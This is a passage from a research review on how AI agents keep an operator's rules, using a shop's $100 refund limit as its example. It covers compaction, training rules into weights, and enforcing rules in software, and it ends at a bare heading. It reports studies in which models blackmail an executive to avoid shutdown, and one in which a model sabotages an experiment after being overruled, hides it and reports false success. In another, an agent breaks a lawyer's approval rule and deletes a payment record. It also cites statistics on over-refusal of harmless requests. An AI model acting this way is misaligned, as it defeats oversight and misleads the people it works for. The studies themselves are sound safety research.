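In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the harness stores the rule separately and reinserts its exact words after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens per compaction and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. Across 84 permitted requests, such as purchases below the limit, agents with the reinserted rule completed 99%, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in an uncompacted conversation.

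Pinning works only for a rule that someone can quote, so it can't protect an unwritten expectation. Chen also reports that pinning can fail when a recent message forged to look like the operator's cancels the rule, because the model can't reliably tell a real update from a fake one.

Restating the rule worked less well in the inbox experiment. When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction not to act, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In one summary that Wang and colleagues show, the task had changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. The restated rule would conflict with that description of the task, which may explain why some deletions continued. The agent was also an older model than most of Chen's. In the shop, a summary containing "refund of $140 agreed" could similarly lead the agent to exceed the $100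 limit, even with the limit back in the context.

The harness also has to identify which sentences are rules. An operator can mark its own rules in advance, but users add others during the conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness then attached to every summary. In tests on conversations of about 100,000 tokens with instructions inserted, the list contained 90–95% of the instructions, while the summaries kept 17% on average. Summaries would probably keep more than that in real use, because the average includes two simple methods that kept almost nothing, and because many of the test conversations were separate chats joined together.

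When the model then had to choose between an answer that followed the instruction and one that didn't, it chose correctly 93–96% of the time with the list and 54% without it, which is close to guessing. The small model read only users' messages, though, so it would record "don't delete anything until I say so" but miss a refund limit that the agent had found in a policy document.

### Long conversations without compaction

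A model can follow a rule less often as a conversation goes on, even though the rule is still in its context. In Canaverde, Alves and colleagues' *SEQUOR* (2026), eleven models answered 50 questions in a row and were told to follow rules about style or format. With one rule, given in the first message, the share of answers that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first and last turns. With three rules from the start, the share that followed all of them fell by 38%, and when the user added the three one at a time, it fell by 63%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the drop was at most 12% with a single rule but 40% when rules accumulated.

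When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, the models' accuracy returned to its initial level, then declined again, often faster than before. This suggests that models follow a rule better when the user has stated it recently, and that an occasional reminder would help. But some of the overall decline may have occurred because the harness deleted the rule, since it dropped old messages whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context.

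*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that models broke prohibitions more often as a conversation went on but kept following requirements. Twelve models investigated a simulated server fault and looked up eight rules in a policy file during their second turn. Three rules required something in every answer, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. Of the three other models with detailed data, two showed the same pattern and the third, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed almost every rule throughout.

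One possible reason is that each answer that obeys a requirement adds an example of it to the context. By turn 16, Mistral's context contained many answers with the incident number. But an answer without bullet points contains no sign of the rule against them. Similarly, a session would contain no example of the refund limit being applied if no customer had yet asked for more than $100.

Gamage's rules concerned formatting, and nobody has shown that a ban on revealing passwords or paying large refunds weakens at the same rate. The final request was also for a detailed incident report, which usually has bullet points. But the contexts never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, so the weakening began long before most harnesses would compact them. The amount of text in the context predicted violations, and the number of turns made almost no difference once Gamage controlled for the amount of text.

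Neither study put its rules in the system prompt, so they don't show how well a refund limit placed there would hold up in a long session. They do suggest that avoiding compaction isn't enough. A larger context delays the point at which a summary can lose the rule, but it also allows more text to build up between the rule and the decision. A short summary with the exact rule reinserted may well be safer than the full conversation, and Chen's agents handled permitted requests slightly better that way.

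## Can safety norms be trained in instead of supplied as text?

A norm in the model's weights takes up no space in the context, and compaction can't remove it. In *Governance Decay*, compaction raised violations of general norms by only 6 percentage points, compared with 50 for organisation-specific rules. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have, in training instead of supplying it as text. The constitution is 20,000 words long (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, *Scaling Laws*, 2026), or 26,000 tokens at about 1.3 tokens per word, and a harness would otherwise have to re-send all of it at every step.

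### How deliberative alignment works

Developers used to train models on a specification only indirectly. They used it to decide which answers were good and trained the model on those judgements, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company instead taught the text of its safety policies to its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer:

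1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It sorts a set of prompts by safety category. For each prompt, it puts the policies for that category in the system prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A second model, which can see the policies, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policies from the examples. Each example now consists of a user's request, reasoning that refers to a policy, and an answer.
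5. OpenAI trains the model to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone.
6. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts without the policies, and the judge, which can still see them, rewards the answers that comply.

Because of step 4, the model must learn to reason about a policy that isn't in its context, which pushes it to store the policy's content in its weights. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code and asks how a porn site can take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls that policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses.

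The final round of training also affects safety. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning kept their reasoning ability and were safer in nearly every risk category than models trained only to imitate examples.

During training, OpenAI picked out the policies that applied to each prompt. Once deployed, the model has to do this by itself. Let r be the chance that it recalls the relevant policy correctly, a′ the chance that it applies a policy it has recalled, and b₀ the chance that it acts correctly with no policy in mind. The chance of right conduct without the text is then

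b = r × a′ + (1 − r) × b₀

This formula has the same form as the one for text in the context, with r in place of p. An agent that fails to recall a policy is in much the same position as one that never opened the document. An agent may also misremember a policy, and then it has no text to check against.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. The other models differ from o1 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether o1 would have done better or worse with the safety policies in its context.

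### Memorised rules and rules in view

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, made a closer comparison on small open models. They wrote 107 safety rules in 21 categories and gave some models a tool for looking them up. They trained other models on STAR-1, a set of about a thousand examples whose reasoning cites safety rules, much like those used in deliberative alignment. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of harmful prompts and five sets of prompts that look alarming but are harmless.

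| What the model had | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No rules and no safety training beyond the original model's | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| A one-sentence reminder in the system prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| A tool for looking up the rules | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Training on STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| Training on STAR-1 plus harmless examples | 84.7% | 15.2% |
| The tool, plus training on examples of its use | 97.2% | 15.0% |
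| The tool, plus those examples and reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% |

One sentence in the system prompt did about as well as training on the mixed STAR-1 examples. The model was safer with the lookup tool than with memorised rules, but it also refused more harmless requests. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they put retrieved rules, or the titles of all 21 categories, in the prompt by default. The models tended to match harmless requests to a prohibited category and refuse them.

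Memorised rules can have the same effect. When asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", the model with mixed STAR-1 training recalled its harassment policy, concluded that winning might demean the wife, and refused. The model in the last row looked up the rules, found that they didn't apply, and gave advice about controlling the centre of the board.

The last row looks better than it is, because the judge that graded the final answers also supplied the rewards during training. The low refusal rate also comes from a single benchmark, OR-Bench, and the training used harmless prompts from that benchmark's larger collection. Refusals on OR-Bench fell from 15.1% for the original model to 5.2%, but on the other four benchmarks they rose from an average of 2.6% to 4.1%, still well below STAR-1's 10.0%.

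Wang and colleagues compared memorising rules with looking them up by rewriting their own training examples, changing "I should retrieve the relevant safety policies" to "According to my safety guidelines". Models trained on the rewritten examples did worse on general reasoning tests than models trained to look rules up with the tool. This is the study's fairest comparison of the two methods, and it suggests that memorising rules can reduce a small model's general ability.

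In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues penalised Qwen3-4B during training whenever it consulted the rules on a harmless prompt, subtracting 0.1 from a maximum reward of 1.5. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped consulting them on such prompts. Its safety score was 98.7%, compared with 99.1% without the penalty, and it refused 5.5% of harmless prompts instead of 4.4%. The model evidently no longer needed the text to recognise most harmless requests. But a developer that rewards agents for finishing quickly could accidentally teach them to skip documents they do need, such as a shop's refund policy.

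*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* reports that training models on short safety codes with example cases made them behave more safely than extensive codes did, and that this behaviour carried over better to new situations. The extensive codes only sometimes improved safety and consistently made models less helpful.

### What the original model leaves behind

Training a model on a specification doesn't erase what it learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by seven stronger ones, then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests whose first response was unsafe got safe responses more than half the time. The models had learned the norm but applied it unreliably, which is a serious weakness in an agent that acts on its first answer.

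Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe responses to the original model. When a response was unsafe, the trained model's internal representation of it was closer to the representation in the same model before safety training. They used this to choose among the eight responses. If h is a model's internal representation at the end of a response r, they chose the response with the lowest cosine similarity,

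cos(h_trained(r), h_original(r))

Picking the response that the two models represented most differently reduced the rate of successful attacks by 28%, 31% and 35% on three benchmarks, while picking at random made almost no difference. The reductions were similar or larger on two of the three benchmarks when the models had also gone through reinforcement learning.

The method requires generating eight responses for each request, and scores fell by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The student models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's model learned from its own. Larger models may retain less of their unsafe behaviour, but these results are a good reason not to treat training in a norm as a guarantee that a model will follow it.

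### Training on reasons

Anthropic found a related problem in its Claude 4 models. In 2025 it tested models from several companies as agents in fictional dilemmas, with access to a company's email. In one, the agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude 4's misbehavior as an agent mainly to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of the safety examples were chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that an agent in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about AIs that turn on people. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the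 AI was not called Claude.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
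| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Surprisingly, misbehaviour fell by only a third in the second row, even though the AI behaved correctly in every training dilemma and those dilemmas closely resembled the tests. To get the explanations in the third row, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, such as to be open and leave final decisions to people. They collected the responses and deleted the instruction before training, as OpenAI does with its policies.

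In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user runs security for a regional power grid, where automatic defences need human approval if they affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the approval delay, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, explains why the limit exists, and suggests faster approval and a tiered system. Claude practises weighing a rule against the pressure to get around it, though the example involves no shutdown threat or blackmail.

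These examples depended on the constitution's text. In the last step of producing them, Claude reread each conversation with the relevant section in its context and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits of the models across a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour on these audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Training directly on a test can therefore leave a developer worse off, because the test no longer reveals a problem that still exists. Anthropic saw this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which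 hadn't trained on such dilemmas.

### Constitutions as training material

A second group of experiments used documents instead of conversations. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other texts that discuss the constitution, and a model was trained on them in the same way as on its original training text. Training on these documents and on stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

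Models learned the constitution's contents better from training on documents than from training on question-and-answer conversations containing the same information. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence that they hadn't merely memorised the words. But models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe, so a model can know a specification well without fully treating it as a description of itself.

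When Kutasov and colleagues later gave several versions of a smaller model the same round of reinforcement learning, the versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools, which suggests that variety in training examples matters in its own right.

A 19% blackmail rate is still high, and most of the experiments used Anthropic's mid-sized and small models. Anthropic applied these methods along with other changes to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so the constitution documents and the advice can't account for all of the improvement in those models.

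### How far does the training carry over?

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

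The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, which used 30 million tokens of nearly identical dilemmas, generalised poorly, and they found a better method only after trying many sets of examples. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it draws on seven more months of experience with stronger models. It suggests that the successes in May were not typical.

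Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer evidence on the other side in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each problem already had public benchmarks, and the agents improved several scores at once, which probably made narrow fixes less likely to score best. Developers have no such benchmarks for situations nobody has thought of, and agents with many tools and long tasks will meet more of these situations than chatbots do.

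### A prohibition in the prompt

Anthropic's 2025 experiments also tested the simplest alternative to training, which is to put the rules in the prompt. The researchers added instructions not to endanger people and not to use employees' personal affairs as leverage. Models blackmailed less often with these instructions, but some still did it. In these tests, p was 1 and a was clearly below 1.

Training later did better on the same kind of test, where Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed in Anthropic's evaluations. This doesn't prove that training generally works better than a written rule, because the prohibition was tested on earlier models and couldn't reduce blackmail in a model that never does it. The 2025 result does show that a model without the right disposition may disobey a short, clear rule when it conflicts with a strong goal.

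Models still fail in new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested twelve models as research agents in a fictional AI laboratory. In the scenario, the agent has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds, and the project lead has heard the objection, restricted the agent's posting rights and written "The decision is made." Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a data file with zeros and reported that the experiment had succeeded.

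Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run. But most of them sometimes stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2. The models' concern for the AI's welfare outweighed an explicit instruction in the context. The researchers had searched for scenarios that cause trouble and refined this one on some of the models, so the counts are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work or which model is safest.

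Another scenario is much more like the shop's refund limit. A founder who is closing a company asks GPT-5.5 to tell the investors how much money they will receive. The company's files contain a note from its lawyer saying that nobody may send this notice until the lawyer has approved the figure. GPT-5.5 sent the notice to all eleven investors and only then opened the folder with the note. It then left a $35,000 payment to the founder out of a draft reply to an investor, and deleted the payment from a spreadsheet at the founder's request. It finally refused when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment.

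General training was enough for GPT-5.5 to recognise forged minutes as wrong, although it did so late. But no model could have learned from general training that this company's lawyer had to approve the figure first, or that the shop's limit was $100.

### The case for reading the specification at run time

A trained-in specification is also harder to correct than one in the context, where a developer can fix a bad rule by editing a file. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI's method helps a well-meaning model avoid mistakes within a fixed written framework, but that if the framework or the model's goals are wrong, it only helps the model do the wrong thing.

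Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, object that one specification can't suit every setting. A storyteller for children must avoid distressing scenes that would be fine in science fiction for adults, and a coding assistant has different limits. Organisations also change their rules, and each change would require more training. Zhang and colleagues propose that the model instead read the specification for its setting and reason about it before answering, which they call test-time deliberation.

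The Align3 method works in three stages within a single answer. The model first reasons about the rules for a helpful answer. Near the end of the model's reasoning, the software inserts the safety rules and the model revises its plan. The model then checks the plan against all the rules before it answers.

They tested it on 1,500 prompts in five settings with about twenty rules each. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores 0. A safe answer that follows a share B of the applicable helpfulness rules scores

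0.3 + 0.7 × B

All the models in the table had the rules for the setting in their prompt.

| Model | Answers that broke no safety rule | Helpfulness rules followed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.7% | 45.4% | 35.0% |
| The same model with Align3 | 58.7% | 57.0% | 42.8% |
| RealSafe-R1-8B, safety-trained on the same base | 83.6% | 37.4% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-14B without reasoning | 64.3% | 70.6% | 51.0% |
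| Qwen3-14B with ordinary reasoning | 70.0% | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B with Align3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5-chat | 93.7% | 82.5% | 82.1% |

Deliberation helps, though about half of the 12-point gain for Qwen3-14B came from turning on ordinary reasoning. It also used few extra tokens, about 1,800 per answer compared with 1,550 for ordinary reasoning.

Among the small models, safety training made RealSafe-R1-8B break far fewer safety rules than Align3 did, but it often refused requests and so followed fewer of the helpfulness rules. Its combined score was still three points higher than Align3's. On this benchmark, the case against training is therefore weaker than the argument about flexibility implies, and it depends on how much an operator minds unnecessary refusals.

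GPT-5-chat did best by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues credit much of this to OpenAI's newer safety training, which rewards a model for giving the most helpful answer that is still safe rather than for choosing between answering and refusing. But the model was also given the text of the local rules, and the benchmark doesn't include a run without that text, so it can't show how much the rules contributed.

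Align3 also avoids the problem of agents that don't look up the rules, because the software supplies them and decides when they appear in the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on single answers, not on agents that take hundreds of steps. In a long task, someone would have to decide which steps get the extra deliberation. For the shop, the obvious one is just before the agent issues a refund.

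## Can an operator's own rulebook be trained in?

The usual way to train in an operator's own rules is context distillation, which aims to raise b (the chance of right conduct without the text) to a (the chance with it). A copy of the model that can't see the rulebook, the student, learns to answer like a copy that can, the teacher. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the technique with a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many evaluations, but not all. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) applied the method to written task instructions.

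Early versions trained the student on the teacher's answers. In a newer version by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student writes the answer y to a request x, and the teacher, which also sees the rulebook c, supplies the probabilities it would have given at each token. Training minimises

L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

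KL is a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the teacher, with the refund policy in view, would ask for approval with probability 0.97 and refund the $140 with probability 0.03, while the student's probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60. Treating each action as one token, the difference at that step is

0.40 × ln(0.40/0.97) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.03) ≈ 1.44

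and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student copies the teacher, so if the teacher misreads the policy, the student learns the misreading too.

Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts for medical questions and for spotting harmful posts into three small models. In all six cases, the distilled model without the prompt beat the original model with it. Llama-3.2-3B answered 59.4% of the medical questions correctly without the prompt, 66.4% with it, and 76.3% without it after distillation. But these prompts help a model with a task it partly knows, and distillation also trained the models on that task, so a rulebook full of arbitrary limits is a harder test.

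### Training in a policy document

In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran that test with artificial policy documents. They could adjust four kinds of complexity: the number of databases, the number of tasks and of values to compute for each, the depth of nested if-then rules, and the difficulty of the user's request. The rules are as arbitrary as a refund limit. For example, one requires the agent to submit the larger of 48 and a certain database entry. The agent succeeds at a task only if every action is correct.

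Even with the policy in context, nested conditions greatly reduced completion rates. Qwen3-32B completed 82% of requests when the policy had five tasks and one level of conditions, 53% with three levels, and 11% with three levels and twelve tasks. The number of databases had little effect.

To train a policy in, Liu and colleagues replaced its text with a short identifier, such as "#P12301", in 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples containing the correct reasoning and tool calls. They also had a language model sort the policy's statements by type and write extra training text for each:

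- For facts, such as how long a refund takes, it wrote paraphrases and questions with answers.
- For rules of behaviour, such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, it wrote about 1,000 demonstrations per rule.
- For conditions, it wrote about 5,000 invented cases per rule, covering both simple conditions and nested ones.

The shop's limit is a simple condition, and the invented cases for it might include refunds of $99, $101 and $140. The model trained on all this material as ordinary text before training on the worked examples. A policy with five tasks and five computed values per task could need up to 125,000 invented cases.

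The table shows success rates for policies with five tasks. The trained models saw only the identifier.

| Model | Levels of conditions | Untrained, policy in context | 30,000 worked examples | Extra text and 1,000 examples | Extra text and 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 57% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4% | 59% | 43% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 36% | 85% |
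| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 44% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62% | 42% | 27% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 16% | 47% |

Qwen2.5 made very large gains, but it could barely use the policy when it had the text, so training must have taught it how to do such tasks as well as what the rules were. Qwen3 could already use the text, and it did slightly worse after training than with the policy in its context, unless the worked examples used reasoning it had written itself. With those examples, it scored 58% on the hardest policy after training, compared with 53% with the policy in its context. Liu and colleagues ran each condition once, so the small differences are uncertain.

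Training cut the input by up to 97.3%. On the retail tasks of τ-Bench, an existing customer-service test, it cut the input by 34.8%, and the success rate rose from 27.0% with the policy in context to 28.7% after training. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 115 tasks, which would mean two more tasks succeeded.

The agent still has to be given the identifier, which Liu and colleagues expect a router or search system to choose from the user's request. If the shop has separate policies for consumers and business customers, and the router picks the wrong one, the agent applies the wrong limit and has no text in its context that could reveal the mistake. A shop with a single policy can put the same identifier in every conversation, but the model must then recall the right clause by itself. Qwen3 kept four policies apart about as well as it had learned each one separately, but nobody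 has shown that this works for hundreds.

### When a rule changes

The easiest way to update a trained-in rule is to state the change in the prompt without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3, telling the trained model which parts of its learned policy had changed. It succeeded at most 27% of the time, compared with 53% for the untrained model with a policy in its context. When they replaced the whole policy and supplied the full text of the new one, the trained model succeeded at most 8% of the time.

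After training on one rulebook, the model was much worse at following another, which is a serious problem for an operator. The success rates don't show whether it was still applying the old rules or had partly lost the ability to follow a written policy.

A different training method did better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, trained a small model on policies for interpreting images and choosing tools. They added reinforcement learning both with and without the policy in the model's context. When the prompt changed the rules, the model's scores on three sets of tasks fell from 66% to 49%, from 85% to 83%, and from 81% to 63%. A prompt can therefore correct a trained-in rule, though the model may follow the correction less reliably than it followed the original.

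The operator can also train the model again. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, wrote 50 facts into a 14-billion-parameter model one after another. They measured how much of the text's benefit survived its removal:

recovered share = (score after training − score before) / (score with the text − score before)

After all 50 updates, the recovered share was 88.9%, and the model kept 99.8% of its performance on other material. But Zhang and colleagues had chosen facts that were compatible with each other, so no update had to replace an earlier one, as changing $100 to $50 would. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that performance can fall over repeated rounds of training an agent on its experience.

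### Separate weights for each operator

A better way to get rid of an old rule is never to put it in the shared model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the add-on has rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The shop can have its own add-on, and a later version can start again from the unchanged W, so the old limit doesn't carry over.

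This also lets one model serve many operators. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes companies running thousands of such add-ons over one shared model. *MinT* (2026) describes a system that names each add-on's revisions and can roll them back, so the shop would at least know which version was running.

Training a separate add-on for every combination of rules would still be impractical, since ten optional policies can be combined in 1,024 ways. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) instead trained a second network to produce add-on weights for whichever safety policies the operator switches on. With all the policies on, a 7-billion-parameter model with these weights gave safe answers 97.6% of the time and used 577 tokens per answer, compared with 93.6% and 2,082 tokens when it had the policies in context instead. The policies covered broad categories such as privacy and violence,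 whereas an operator's rules are much more specific.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) goes further, with a network that converts any document into add-on weights in one pass. As *vSFT* (2026) points out, an operator could then store and edit the rules as text and generate the weights only when needed. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a generator that can be moved to a new base model with little compute, which matters because an add-on trained for one model generally won't work with its successor.

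Generated weights would answer most of the objections about updating if they worked on whole rulebooks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Doc-to-LoRA recovered 95% of the text's benefit for a single fact but only 24% for a batch of facts about 800 tokens long, and a shop's policies would easily be longer than that.

### Damage to other abilities

The harm to a model's other abilities depends heavily on the training method. Zhang and colleagues trained notes on simulated household chores into GPT-OSS-20B in two ways. Both recovered nearly all of the notes' benefit, but one kept 95% of the model's performance on unrelated tests and the other only 23%. Liu and colleagues' model lost almost none of its general instruction-following but became very bad at reading new policies, so a standard benchmark can miss damage to the ability an operator most needs.

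Training in a prohibition may also affect behavior it wasn't meant to cover. When Zhang and colleagues trained models not to answer questions about certain people and things, the models' scores on closely related questions fell by 9 to 20 points, while general reasoning fell by about 3 points at most. An agent trained not to pay large refunds might also hesitate to offer store credit or replacement goods, and the shop would have to test for that.

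### Checking which rule is in force

The shop can't find its $100 limit by reading the agent's weights. It could ask the agent what the limit is, but the answer may not match what the agent does. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3 about its trained-in policy. As the number of worked examples rose from 1,000 to 30,000, its score for answering these questions fell from 59 to 13 out of 100, while its success at the tasks rose from 16% to 47%. Using the extra text in the same training stage as the worked examples kept the score at 61 but slightly lowered task success.

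The agent's stated reasons can mislead as well. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes how a student model trained on answers written with guidance in context can learn to refer to that guidance after it has been removed. The shop's agent could cite "the refund policy above" when its context contains no refund policy.

That leaves testing what the agent does, which takes more than one test. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) withheld skills from four models and used individual tasks to judge whether each model could manage without them. Verdicts from different tasks agreed only moderately (κ = 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nearly half of the high scores came from tasks on which no model benefited from the skill, so those scores were little evidence of whether a model had learned it.

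### Keeping a short text as well

Training the rulebook in and also leaving a short version in the prompt can make the agent worse. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models in 14 set-ups and then gave the models the original text back. Accuracy fell in eight of them. Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and 15.7% of the answers it had got right without the prompt became wrong. The models trained on image and tool policies also did worse on all three sets of tasks when the policies were back in their prompts.

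The cause seems to be that ordinary distillation trains the student only without the text, so training doesn't control how it behaves when the text returns. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answering differently with and without the text. This cut overturned answers to 1.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and reduced harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups. But they tested only with the original text put back in the prompt. A model that has learned to give the same answer with or without "$100" in the prompt might also give that answer when the prompt contains "$50".

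### Changing the limit from $100 to $50

Suppose the shop has trained in its $100 limit and now lowers it to $50. Of its next 1,000 refund requests, 600 are for $50 or less, 250 are for over $50 and up to $100, and 150 are for over $100. The old and new rules differ only for the 250 in the middle, so an agent that follows the old rule perfectly gets those wrong and the other 750 right. Testing it on the $140 grinder wouldn't show which rule it follows, because both require approval.

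Suppose the shop adds "the limit is now $50" to the prompt, and the agent follows the prompt rather than its training with probability u. The agent then makes 250 × (1 − u) mistakes, which is 25 at u = 0.9 and 125 at u = 0.5. One changed number is much simpler than Liu and colleagues' altered policies, so u is probably higher than their results suggest, but the shop would have to measure it.

To change the weights properly, the shop edits the policy and has the teacher answer the training requests again, because the old examples of $80 refunds made without approval are now wrong. It trains a new add-on from the original model, tests it on amounts such as $50, $51, $75 and $100, and then switches over, keeping the old version in case of trouble. The agent uses the old limit until the switch. If the rule had been in the system prompt, the shop would only have needed to change one number.

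The shop could instead train in the procedure but leave out the number. The training examples would state different limits, perhaps $30, $75 or $200, so the model learns to find the current limit, compare the amount with it and ask for approval when needed. *BabelSafe* (2026) offers some support for this approach. Its safety filter receives the current rules with every request, and it judged requests about equally well under rules from its first and second rounds of training. The shop could then change its limit without retraining, but the agent would still need the number in its context when it decides.

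## Can software supply or enforce the rule at the moment of action?

The $100 limit matters only when the agent is about to pay a customer. The harness runs every tool call, so it can recognise that moment even if the rule's text isn't in the agent's context. An operator can therefore let software decide when the rule comes into play, in one of three ways:

- The harness inserts the rule's text when the agent asks for a certain tool, and the model then decides again.
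- The tool refuses to run until a condition holds, such as a supervisor's approval on record.
- A second model compares the proposed action with the policy, and passes or blocks it.

### Inserting the text

When the shop's agent asks to refund $140, the harness can hold the request, add the refund policy to the context and call the model again. This raises p, the chance that the text is there when the agent decides, to 1 without adding the policy to conversations about delivery times. The customer's wording doesn't affect this, because "it came broken, what can you do for me?" leads to the same refund tool as an explicit request.

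Agents don't always follow the rules that software gives them. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 19 coding tasks with 29 preferences taken from users' earlier corrections, such as cleaning up temporary files. Agents met 31.6% of the preferences with no rules, 55.0% with all the rules in context, and 54.0% with only the rules that applied to the task, so selecting the relevant rules didn't improve compliance. When software also checked the agents' behaviour against the rules during the work, compliance rose to 70.1%.

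*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a similar result from poker, where three models didn't reliably follow the decision rule even when it was in the prompt. One of them, Claude Haiku, had more trouble applying the rule than knowing it. Comparing $140 with $100 is much easier than applying poker theory, so inserting the rule would probably prevent most of the shop's mistakes, but it can't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

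### Where the check sits

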